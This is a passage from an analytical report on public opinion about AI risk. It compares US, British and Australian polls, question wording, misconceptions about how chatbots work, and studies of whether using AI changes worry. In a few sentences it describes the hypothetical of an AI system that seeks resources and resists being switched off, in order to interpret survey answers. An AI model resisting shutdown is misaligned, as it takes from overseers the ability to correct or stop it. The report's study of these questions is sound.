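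| Series | What the figures measure | Middle answer | Sample | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Equally both | Probability | 2021: 37%; 2022: 38%; 2023: 52%; 2024: 51%; 2025: 50%; 2026: 52% |
| Gallup, US | AI does more harm than good | Equal harm and good | Probability | 2023: 40%; 2025: 31%; 2026: 39% |
| YouGov, US | Concerned that AI will end the human race | None | Opt-in | Apr 2023: 46%; Nov 2023: 43%; late 2024: 36%; Mar 2025: 37%; Jun 2025: 43%; spring 2026: 45% |
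| YouGov, US | AI's effects on society will be negative | Neither positive nor negative | Opt-in | Dec 2024: 34%; Mar 2025: 40%; Apr 2025: 41%; Jun 2025: 47%; spring 2026: 46% |
| Research!America, US | AI presents significant risks to my quality of life | None | Zogby Analytics polls of adults | 2020 or 2023: about 33%; 2026: 49% |
| Lowy Institute, Australia | AI's risks outweigh its benefits | None | Australian public | 2024: 52%; 2026: 64% |
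| YouGov, Britain | AI is a top threat to human survival | Not applicable | YouGov tracker | Up 10 points in 2023 |

### Why the series differ on timing

Some of the disagreement comes from when each series started. Gallup's figures and YouGov's American figures on extinction begin in 2023, so they miss the jump that Pew recorded and start near the top. Someone who saw only Gallup's results from 2023 to 2025 would conclude that Americans were getting used to AI. Lowy's series begins in 2024, when worry was falling on some American measures. If Australians followed a similar path, part of their 12-point rise may be a recovery from an unmeasured dip.

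Worry fell after 2023 in the Gallup and YouGov polls but not in Pew's, and starting dates do not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Pew asks people to compare their concern about AI with their excitement. A person who in 2023 found AI both alarming and exciting, but slightly more alarming, might by 2025 find it mildly annoying and not exciting at all. That person would give Pew the same answer both times, but might well stop telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good. Someone whose mild unease had grown into dread would also give Pew the same answer both times. Pew's flat results since 2023 therefore show that the balance between concern and excitement has been stable, but not how strongly people feel. No one seems to have tested this explanation, which would take a poll that asked the same people all the questions.

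Answers also depend on whether a poll asks about society or people's own lives. In the months when YouGov found a 13-point rise in the share expecting AI to harm society, Pew found no change in how people felt about AI in daily life. A person can be comfortable with the AI on their phone and still conclude from the news that AI will harm the country. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 46% expected negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. Extinction is even further from daily life, so opinions about it probably depend more on what people have recently heard.

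The type of sample seems less important for timing, since Gallup's random panel and YouGov's opt-in panel both show a dip. Opt-in panels are generally better at measuring change than levels. If a panel's members are always 5 points more worried than the public, every reading is 5 points too high, but the trend is still accurate. The trend can also be wrong if the panel's membership changes or if its members react to AI sooner than other people.

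The context of a question can also affect the answers. In both of its April 2023 polls, YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 69% in the large poll and 61% among the third of respondents in the second poll who read the same wording. Some of the gap may be due to news or chance, because the large poll came soon after technology leaders published a letter calling for a pause, and a group of about 330 people has a margin of error of more than 5 points. By contrast, adding the critics' arguments to the question barely changed support, which was 60%. Since two polls taken days apart differed by 8 points, a single rise or fall of that size should be interpreted with caution.

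Overall worry about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2026 in the three American survey series with readings from both years, although AI systems became far more capable. Pew's figure was 52% both times, Gallup's went from 40% to 39%, and YouGov's figure for extinction went from 46% to 45%. Within these totals, groups moved in opposite directions, most obviously political groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were worried rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the conservative share stayed at about 45%.

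None of the rival views of the public fits all of this evidence. On the plain-idea view, people would become worried without a disaster, and in 2023 they did. But the fall in concern about extinction during 2024 fits the complacency view, since people may have relaxed as months passed without a disaster. Or the worry may have faded, as it did in the United States after Fukushima, because the news moved on to other subjects.

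### Where Americans stood in 2026

For the current position, Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all of them based on probability samples. In every survey, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. Four of the surveys can be set side by side:

| Survey | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned or more excited? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
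| Gallup, May | More harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June and July | Effect on the US over ten years? | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good? | 55% | None | 34% |

The fifth was an Ipsos poll from October, in which 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

Roser calls the overall result consistent, and the polls do agree on the direction, but the size of the gap varies. Negative views outnumber positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey and by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. The middle answer accounts for much of this difference. Quinnipiac didn't offer one, and 34% of its respondents were positive, almost four times the share in Gallup's poll, while the negative share was less than one and a half times Gallup's. People who lean towards a good opinion of AI seem to choose the middle answer more readily than people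 who lean towards a bad one. This is only a guess, because the questions differ in other ways, but it suggests that the small share of positive answers in Pew's survey does not necessarily mean that few people see some good in AI.

Many of the people in the middle seem to be both excited and concerned. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about the two separately and found 35% very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% very or somewhat concerned. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% of Americans must be both.

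The wording of the middle answer also matters. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked what AI's impact on the United States would be over ten years, and 32% chose the middle answer, that it would be equally positive and negative. In June and July, 35% did. The negative share went from 42% to 39%, a change well within sampling error. YouGov asked a similar question about society that spring, with "neither positive nor negative" as the middle answer, and only 17% chose it. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and destroy jobs can honestly choose "equal" but not "neither". The positive share was 31% in YouGov's poll and 17% in Annenberg's first one. YouGov's opt-in panel could also explain some of that gap.

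When polls ask about human extinction, the choice of verb may affect the answers more than anything else. In spring 2026, YouGov found 45% of Americans concerned that AI *will cause* the end of the human race. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned that future AI systems *could potentially threaten* human survival. In December 2025, YouGov had found 75% of Britons concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. Some opinions may have changed between spring and September, and the American polls used different kinds of sample. But the 28-point gap between them is twice the size of Pew's jump in 2023, and it takes much less to worry that AI could threaten humanity than that it will end it. Naming the technology makes less difference. Early in 2026, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the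 human race, close to the figure for AI.

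## Do people who worry about AI understand the danger and treat it as a priority?

Changing the verb in a survey question can move the share of people worried about AI and human survival by almost 30 points, so the answers may not reflect much thought. Someone who says they are very concerned may have a clear idea of how people could lose control of AI, or may never have considered it before the survey. Surveys give a better idea of which is true when they ask how chatbots work, what could go wrong with them and what the country's main problems are.

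### What people think a chatbot does

A chatbot runs on a language model, which contains billions of adjustable numbers. Its makers use a computer to tune these numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, then train it further to give useful answers. Nobody writes the answers or the rules for producing them by hand.

The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what AI does when it responds to a prompt. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Choosing at random among the four options would give 25%. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reports that 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script, and 6% that a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the correct option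 and 44% the database.

The database answer is more reasonable than it looks, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. In the interviews for *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), one participant already assumed that the chat summarised the same sources as the ordinary search engine, while another said "I genuinely don't understand".

Many people seem to expect chatbots to make mistakes, although Mishra worries that those who picture a database will take the answers for verified facts. People can know that a machine makes mistakes and still have the wrong idea of why. For *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults online in October 2025. About 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 53% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

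For existential risk, the more important misconception is that people decide everything an AI system does. If engineers had written a chatbot's answers, they could delete the dangerous ones. Eom and colleagues found that 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed and 25% did neither. The statement is ambiguous, since a system that causes damage while carrying out an instruction has in some sense done what it was told. Still, anyone who fully believes it should reject the second step of the argument that AI could cause extinction, in which the system seeks resources and resists being switched off without anyone asking it to.

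These results partly support Katja Grace's guess that many people think somebody programmed modern AI by hand. Only a fifth chose the script, the option closest to her guess, but people who imagine a database may also think somebody filled it with answers.

### Faults people notice and faults they miss

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of whether people can foresee particular faults. The Carnegie Mellon University team wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot, two for each of 12 "failure modes", or recurring ways generative AI goes wrong. Four specialists checked each scenario, and at least three of them agreed with the intended failure mode in 21 cases. The researchers discussed the other three and moved two of them to different failure modes.

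In August 2025 the team recruited 960 Americans through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Each participant read one scenario. About half saw only the task, such as asking the chatbot for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to say what could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong (the recipe included a cereal that contained nuts) and judged how likely something similar was in real life. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

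Among those who had to predict the fault, 27% mentioned false or invented information and 28% mentioned an answer that was poor in some other way. When all participants explained their general opinion of what AI can do, the figures were 15% and 11%, and 55% of the explanations were entirely positive. One participant called AI "non biased and fact based". In both settings, people rarely mentioned malicious use or how companies collect and use data.

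Li and colleagues conclude that people notice faults in a chatbot's output but often miss those that arise earlier, when companies design and release it. This is plausible, because a user can see an invented fact but can't see where the training data came from. However, the study measured what came to mind rather than what people knew. Someone thinking about a friend's allergy has little reason to bring up copyright. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, which the researchers acknowledge may have discouraged people from thinking about malicious users.

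People did better when they only had to recognise a fault. They generally rated faults in how people use AI as more likely than other faults. Everyone who read about students handing in essays written by the chatbot called this very likely, but only one person said the same about a chatbot replying with gibberish.

The harms people predicted depended more on the task than on the fault. Two scenarios involved the same failure of common sense. When the chatbot told a quiz organiser that no African country begins with K, people expected false beliefs to spread. In the nut allergy scenario, they expected injury. They predicted much the same harms whether or not they had read about the fault, so they were probably reasoning from what was at stake. This works well for recipes and quizzes, but it helps much less with a system more capable than any people have used, because they have no familiar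 task to reason from.

The participants also had far more experience with AI than the public. Some 93% used generative AI and 85% used ChatGPT, whereas a Pew survey the team cites found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Other Americans would probably notice fewer faults in ChatGPT's output. None of the 12 failure modes involves a system that pursues its own aims, so the study can't show whether people understand how humans might lose control of AI.

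### Overrating one's own understanding

Most Americans think they know what AI is. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll of 1,128 adult citizens, 16% said they understood a great deal about what AI is and 46% said a fair amount. Confidence fell with age, from 34% of people under 30 claiming a great deal of understanding to 5% of those over 64.

People often overestimate how well they understand how things work. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and gave lower ratings when asked again. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, perhaps because people can easily check whether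 they remember a name.

Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who tried to explain a political policy then rated their understanding of it lower and became more moderate about it. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the work in 2021, ratings of understanding fell again, but people's positions did not become more moderate. So asking people to explain how AI might cause a catastrophe would probably make them less sure that they understand it, without necessarily changing how worried they are.

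The gap between the 62% who told YouGov they understood what AI is and the 28% who gave Searchlight the right answer is only weak evidence of the same illusion, because the figures come from different polls and people can know what AI is without knowing how it works. Rozenblit and Keil also found that people overrated their understanding more when more of a device's parts were visible. A chatbot has no visible parts, so people may be less overconfident about it than about a bicycle. A proper test would have the same people rate their understanding of AI, explain how it works and then rate their understanding again.

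### Bad people or runaway machines?

People who worry about AI harming humanity more often worry about humans misusing it than about AI acting on its own. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that AI would not harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

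People can reasonably choose misuse, since a terrorist with a capable chatbot is a real danger and may also seem the nearer one. The question asked only which concern was greater, so many of the 52% who chose misuse may worry about both. The 33% who chose the other danger are still a large share for one with no human culprit, especially since pollsters were asking about it well before anything like it had happened on a large scale.

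The preference for human culprits fits the common belief that AI only does what people tell it to do. People who believe this would see few ways for AI to cause a catastrophe other than misuse or a badly worded instruction. No survey seems to have asked the same people about both, so this connection is a guess. It would matter for policy, because people who fear only criminals and hostile governments might be content with rules about who may use powerful AI and see no need to limit what a careful company may build.

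Quinnipiac's question doesn't show what the 33% think an autonomous agent would do, or why. They could be picturing software that resists being switched off because that would stop it finishing a task, or Denise's robots, which start to hate us.

### Are the answers real beliefs?

Some people who answer a poll question had no opinion on it before they were asked. The political scientist Philip Converse called their answers non-attitudes. He studied Americans who were interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that on some issues, such as whether to leave electricity and housing to private business, many people changed their answers as if at random. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had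 one.

Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability Converse had found came from vague questions, which a person with a settled view could reasonably answer differently on different days. Questions about whether AI could threaten humanity are also vague, so unstable answers to them do not necessarily mean that people have no opinion.

YouGov found that 46% of respondents were concerned about extinction from AI in 2023 and 45% in 2026, but this steadiness is weak evidence that individuals hold stable views. The total would also stay steady if people answered at random. Pollsters would have to question the same people twice to see whether individuals stand by their answers.

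Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, could also inflate worry. Researchers can check for it by wording some statements the opposite way. When Eom and colleagues included the false statement that AI will never make things up if it is connected to the internet, 68% disagreed and fewer than 9% agreed, so respondents were clearly not agreeing with everything. However, the statement that AI can only do what humans tell it to do had no opposite version, so the share who actually believe it may be somewhat below 41.5%.

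Polls about extinction usually ask how concerned people are, which avoids the agree-or-disagree format but may still prompt worry by naming a danger. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that Americans also report concern about unlikely causes of extinction, such as infertility and alien invasion. Most of this concern disappears when people have to choose among causes. When YouGov let people pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, 2% chose aliens and 3% a zombie apocalypse. Some people were evidently joking, but jokes can't explain most of the 16% who chose AI.

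#### Concern mixes likelihood with badness

A more specific objection is that YouGov's question can be read in two ways. Asked how concerned they are about AI ending the human race, some people may say how worried they are, given how likely they think it is. Others may say how bad it would be if it happened, and almost everyone should be "very concerned" in that sense.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin have shown that people often say "50%" when they mean they have no idea, which would push the median up.

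The objection shows that "45% are concerned" does not mean "45% expect extinction". The concern may still be reasonable and sincere, since even Denise's 3% would justify a great deal of it.

#### Does anyone think of AI without a prompt?

Asking people to name risks in their own words avoids suggesting AI to them. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults on Prolific to list the three things most likely to make humanity extinct in the next 100 years. After weighting the sample to match the population, the researchers estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events were at 25%.

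When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI. The effect of offering a list is probably larger than these figures suggest, because people in the open survey nearly always gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents typically picked two. Climate change, pandemics and cosmic events scored 1.25 to 1.5 times as high in the open survey as in YouGov's. If AI had followed the same pattern, it would have scored 21% to 26% in the open survey.

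Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons why people might not name AI unprompted but choose it from a list. They may not think of AI until someone mentions it, then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, a fear that seeing it on a list would remove. The first reason would mean that many prompted answers are new opinions, while the second would mean that people already held them but kept them to themselves.

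A place in the top three is also a demanding test, because someone who believes that AI is dangerous but that war, climate change and disease are worse will not name it. British supporters of the Reform party were the most likely to mention AI, although the party's manifesto did not list it as a concern. Rethink Priorities suspects that they had room for AI in their top three because so few of them named climate change.

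In the United States, unprompted mentions have risen sharply. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise awareness of existential risk, has put a similar question to about 300 Americans at a time on Prolific. The share naming AI, robots or computers was:

| Survey | Named AI among three possible causes of extinction |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
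| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

With samples this small, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the latest rise of 10 points exceeds the margin of error. The Existential Risk Observatory itself says that the 34% means little on its own, because some participants do not take the questions seriously. Prolific's users also differ from the public, as the Carnegie Mellon sample shows, and may have picked up the idea sooner. This could be why more people named AI unprompted in December 2025 (24%) than chose it from YouGov's list that August (16%), the reverse of the British pattern.

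The change over time is more informative than the level of concern in any one year. Between April 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction from AI hardly changed, but the share of Prolific users who named AI without a prompt nearly tripled. If Prolific users resemble the public in this respect, about as many people as before worry about the idea when a pollster raises it, but far more now think of it themselves. This weakens the objection that people's poll answers are shallow, compared with 2023. It doesn't show that people understand how AI could cause extinction, because a participant who writes only "robots" counts as aware.

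### Why so few people make it a priority

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the starkest contrast between fearing AI and treating it as a priority. The online magazine polled 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

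From these figures, about 2% of voters both think extinction likely and prioritise AI (27% minus the 25% who think it likely but don't prioritise AI). That is 7% of those who think extinction likely. Another 4% of voters prioritise AI without thinking extinction likely, which is 5 or 6% of the remaining 73%. Rounding could shift these percentages by a few points, but voters who think AI will probably kill everyone seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a top issue. Most voters who prioritise AI must have other reasons, such as jobs.

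Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), a July telephone poll of 1,200 randomly chosen adults, asked an open question about the most important problem facing the country. Twenty-eight percent named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, and 11% each the economy in general and the cost of living. Fewer than 0.5% named the advance of computers or technology, the category that would cover AI. The share was just as low in every earlier month of 2026 except April, when it was 1%. Some people who were thinking of AI may have mentioned jobs instead, but only 1% named unemployment in July.

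Put side by side, the American results fall as the question demands more:

| What the respondent had to do | Pollster and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Be concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| Be concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, spring 2026 | 45% |
| Name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction | Existential Risk Observatory, later in 2026 | 34% |
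| Call extinction from AI likely | The Argument, May and June 2026 | 27% |
| Pick AI from a list of likely causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| Put AI among the top two issues | The Argument, May and June 2026 | 6% |
| Name technology as the country's most important problem | Gallup, July 2026 | Under 0.5% |

Few people name AI as the country's most important problem, but few name other potential catastrophes either. In YouGov's poll, 55% picked nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. In Gallup's, 2% named war in general or the fear of it, 1% the environment, and fewer than 0.5% disease. Gallup asks about the most important problem "facing this country today", which steers people towards things that have already gone wrong. AI's low rank is therefore poor evidence that people take it less seriously than other catastrophes.

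#### Does the danger stay theoretical?

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks AI will remain a theoretical danger to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares this to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court ended it.

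People see AI as a greater danger to others than to themselves. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Americans considered AI very or extremely risky for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves. YouGov found that 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 22% of workers were worried about their current job. Extinction would include the respondent, so someone who sees a risk only to society is probably not thinking about extinction.

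The Argument also reports that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where it says AI has already made the most difference. Few voters write software, so most must have learned about AI's effect on software engineering from other people or the news. That suggests a danger can become concrete to people it hasn't affected personally, a somewhat milder version of Jain's theory.

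Trippenbach and colleagues largely accept this explanation and propose campaigning on harms close to daily life, such as harms to employment, relationships and mental health. However, visible harm is not enough to push an issue up the list, because people also weigh it against other current problems. Americans have seen years of fires, floods and heatwaves from climate change, yet the environment still reached only 1% in July 2026.

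#### Do people feel powerless?

People might not list AI as a priority because they see nothing they could do about it. In the study by Li and colleagues, 49% of participants said governments or regulators should deal with AI's harms and 47% said AI companies should, but only 7% named the general public. One participant complained that the industry "has free range to just run right over consumers". A Quinnipiac University poll also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

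Powerlessness is a poor explanation for why AI ranks low among the problems people name to pollsters, though it may well explain why worried people do not write to their representatives or join a campaign. Naming a problem takes almost no effort, even if the problem seems hopeless. Inflation and bad leadership rank near the top, and an individual can do no more about them than about AI. People have not given up on remedies either, since a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

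#### Or are the answers shallow?

If people say that extinction is likely without really believing it, they have no reason to rank it highly. The best evidence for this is the calculation from The Argument's figures, in which voters who say AI will probably kill everyone are barely more likely than other voters to rank AI highly. We would expect a large difference if they believed it. Denise, who puts the chance at 3%, can reasonably worry more about her rent, but that order of priorities is much harder to defend for someone who thinks extinction is probable.

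Some of the 27% may have had a distant date in mind, and a voter who expects extinction in 300 years can sensibly put health care first. The reported result doesn't rule this out. Powerlessness may still explain the answers of a small group who think no election will affect the outcome. But these two groups seem unlikely to account for nine in ten of the people who called extinction likely. Many of them were probably expressing unease about AI in the strongest terms the pollster offered.

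That unease can still be genuine. The answers about safety standards roughly suggest that a person may have no definite view about extinction and yet firmly distrust AI companies and want somebody to control them. Events could quickly lead such people to treat AI as a priority, or they could lose interest if news coverage shifted to other topics. Jain says that anyone who claims to know the political implications "is lying, honestly".

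## Does first-hand experience of AI raise or lower worry?

If the danger of AI seems theoretical to people who haven't felt its effects, using AI might make the danger seem real. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that about four in five Americans had used or interacted with AI in the past month, and a third had done so many times or almost every day.

### The argument for gradual release

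OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long argued that society needs this experience. In 2023 it set out the reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is generally smarter than humans:

1. Nobody can plan well for AGI in a vacuum, and most expert predictions about AI have been wrong.
2. If companies release a series of gradually stronger systems, people can "personally experience the benefits and downsides" while mistakes are still fairly cheap.
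3. Society can then adapt its economy, pass regulations and work out what it wants from AI.
4. This makes it less likely that humanity will have only one chance to get AGI right.

One objection is that pleasant everyday use teaches people nothing about dangers that are rare or still to come. Suppose Denise uses a chatbot to write a thousand good notes to parents. She learns a lot about how well it writes, but nothing about whether people could switch off a much more capable system. She may still feel reassured because of the description-experience gap, which is people's tendency to give rare events less weight when they learn about risks from experience rather than from descriptions.

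OpenAI has made two predictions that, if correct, would make this problem worse. In 2023 it wrote that even a transition that starts slowly would probably happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", which would leave the public the least time to learn about the most dangerous systems. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it predicts that daily life will "feel surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress, in which case people would get little warning from daily life.

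Researchers and regulators also learn from released systems, which is part of the argument for gradual release, but surveys can test only the claim about the public. If that claim is right, people who use AI should learn about its dangers as well as its benefits. If the objection is right instead, using AI should reassure them even about dangers they have never encountered.

### Users and non-users

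People who use AI are generally more hopeful about it. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one. Weekly users made up about a third of the public. Given the totals for all Americans, about 14% of everyone else must have expected a positive effect and about 56% a negative one.

Yet two years earlier, frequent users had been more worried about extinction. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of people who never used them. ChatGPT was then less than five months old, so frequent users were probably an unusual group. The poll of 1,000 people also can't have included many of them.

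Annenberg's 2026 survey allows a comparison between light users, who had used AI between once and a few times in the past month, and heavy users, who had used it more often.

| Share expecting AI to have a negative effect over ten years on ... | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
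| The accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much less negative than non-users overall, but just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Only 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The size of the overall gap is uncertain because it was 25 points in this survey but only 12 in February and March, when far more non-users were unsure.

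Annenberg did not ask about extinction, so its results can't show whether the 2023 pattern still holds. The nearest evidence is a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll that asked people how much they felt they knew about AI. Half of those who said "a great deal" were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said "hardly anything". The first group was also more excited (44% to 12%). People who follow AI closely may feel more strongly about it in both directions, which could partly explain why frequent users were more worried in 2023.

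Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, also found that users were more positive, but only slightly less worried. In May 2024 they asked 1,330 Americans to rate their concern, from 1 to 7, about eight possible outcomes, including faked election clips, losing a satisfying job to AI, and kindergarten children who prefer robot kittens to people. Those who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower on concern than those who hadn't, and 0.86 points higher on a separate seven-point scale of support for developing AI.

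Palm and colleagues adjusted these figures for gender, race, education, income, party, religiosity and attitudes to science and innovation, but age does not appear among the adjustments. Their list of outcomes included conscious robots but not extinction or loss of control. The results suggest that users want AI more than non-users do but worry almost as much about its everyday harms.

### Why these gaps don't show what use does

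People who already dislike AI have a good reason not to use it. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 48% of the British public would rather avoid AI. If many of these people do avoid it, non-users will be more pessimistic about it than users, even if using AI never changes anyone's mind.

*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) compared American users and non-users of generative AI in a survey from August 2024. Users had about 42% lower odds than non-users of giving a more negative answer about AI's impact, after adjustment for age, gender, race, education, income, region and political ideology. Even with these adjustments, a single survey can't show whether using AI made people optimistic or optimistic people chose to try it.

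Age probably explains part of the 2023 result on extinction. In that poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Frequent users were 26 points more likely than non-users to be concerned. For age alone to produce a gap that large, nearly all frequent users would have to be under 30 and nearly all non-users 65 or over. The two groups can't have differed in age nearly that much, so something else must have contributed. The poll's results on nuclear weapons are consistent with age playing a part, because worry about them was about the same among users and non-users, and also the same among young and old people.

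In 2026, age had the opposite effect on the general question. Annenberg found that people aged 65 and over were the least likely to use AI, but only 30% of them expected it to harm the country, compared with 47% of adults under 30. Non-users were more negative even though they were older on average, so comparing users and non-users of the same age would probably widen the gap.

Some of the apparent effect of using AI could also come from having the kind of education and job in which AI is helpful. Americans with graduate degrees are about twice as likely to use AI at work as those without college degrees, and Palm and colleagues found that more educated people were more supportive of developing AI.

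### What happens when researchers choose the users

Researchers can avoid self-selection by deciding at random who uses AI. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, did this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age people in Britain, all of whom had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone improved an email about a workplace dispute, compared the persuasiveness of two opposing texts and answered questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

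People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it. They were also more likely to expect AI to benefit people like them. On average, their expectations about losing their own jobs did not change.

This is good evidence that using AI can itself reduce worry, even about humanity's future. It also supports the objection to gradual release, because people don't learn whether a future system could escape human control by using AI to improve an email. A likely explanation is the affect heuristic, by which finding ChatGPT useful made AI seem safer. Some participants may instead have decided that ChatGPT was too weak to threaten humanity, but that probably wasn't the main reason, since the vast majority of users found it useful.

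Haslberger and colleagues asked about attitudes in the same half-hour session, so the effect may not have lasted. Another experiment gives some reason to think it wouldn't. In early 2023, Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and introduced half of them to ChatGPT. That half became both more concerned and more excited about AI's effects on their occupation, but neither effect was still present two weeks later, even though 34% of them had used ChatGPT at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the others.

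Unpleasant experiences may not change people's wider views either. In another experiment in 2023, researchers hired more than 1,500 American online workers and told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had assigned their task. Some missed out on a better-paid task they wanted. Workers who were told an algorithm had assigned their task were less satisfied and put in less effort. But several days later, they were no more opposed than the others to using algorithms in areas such as policing and parole. They apparently didn't connect their own treatment with these wider uses.

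Studies that follow users for longer give the gradual-release argument a little more support. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed staff at a state transportation department before and after a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Worries about accuracy and privacy fell, but participants paid more attention to over-reliance and loss of skills. They seem to have learned about a harm they could notice in themselves.

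People's feelings about AI may also fade as it becomes routine. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated themselves as more dependent on AI over more than a year, while their positive and negative attitudes towards it both weakened. Neither this study nor the Copilot trial randomly assigned anyone to go without AI, so something other than using AI may have caused the changes. But if these changes are typical, the public could come to rely on AI more while thinking less about whether it is dangerous.

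### Experience of lost work

Using AI might alert workers to the danger of job loss, because someone who watches AI do part of their job can imagine it doing the rest. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis reports on Gallup surveys of American workers from 2023 to early 2026. In most of them, workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think that technology would very probably eliminate their job within five years. Still, only about 3% or 4% of all workers thought so.

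Makridis concludes that using AI raises anxiety about losing one's job, but Gallup also found more fear in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks. A translator who often uses AI may fear for her job because AI can translate, and she might be just as afraid if she never used it. The effect of management is better established, because Gallup tracked the same workers over time. Frequent use was associated with less additional fear among workers who felt respected or believed that their employer cared about their wellbeing.

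A survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 found the opposite relationship, with 44% of regular AI users thinking AI would limit their future job opportunities, compared with 71% of those who had never tried it (Axios, *AI users see brighter job futures, study says*, 2025). The two results are compatible, because someone can expect AI to eliminate their current job and still expect their AI skills to help them find another. Young people who are confident about their careers may also be quicker to try AI.

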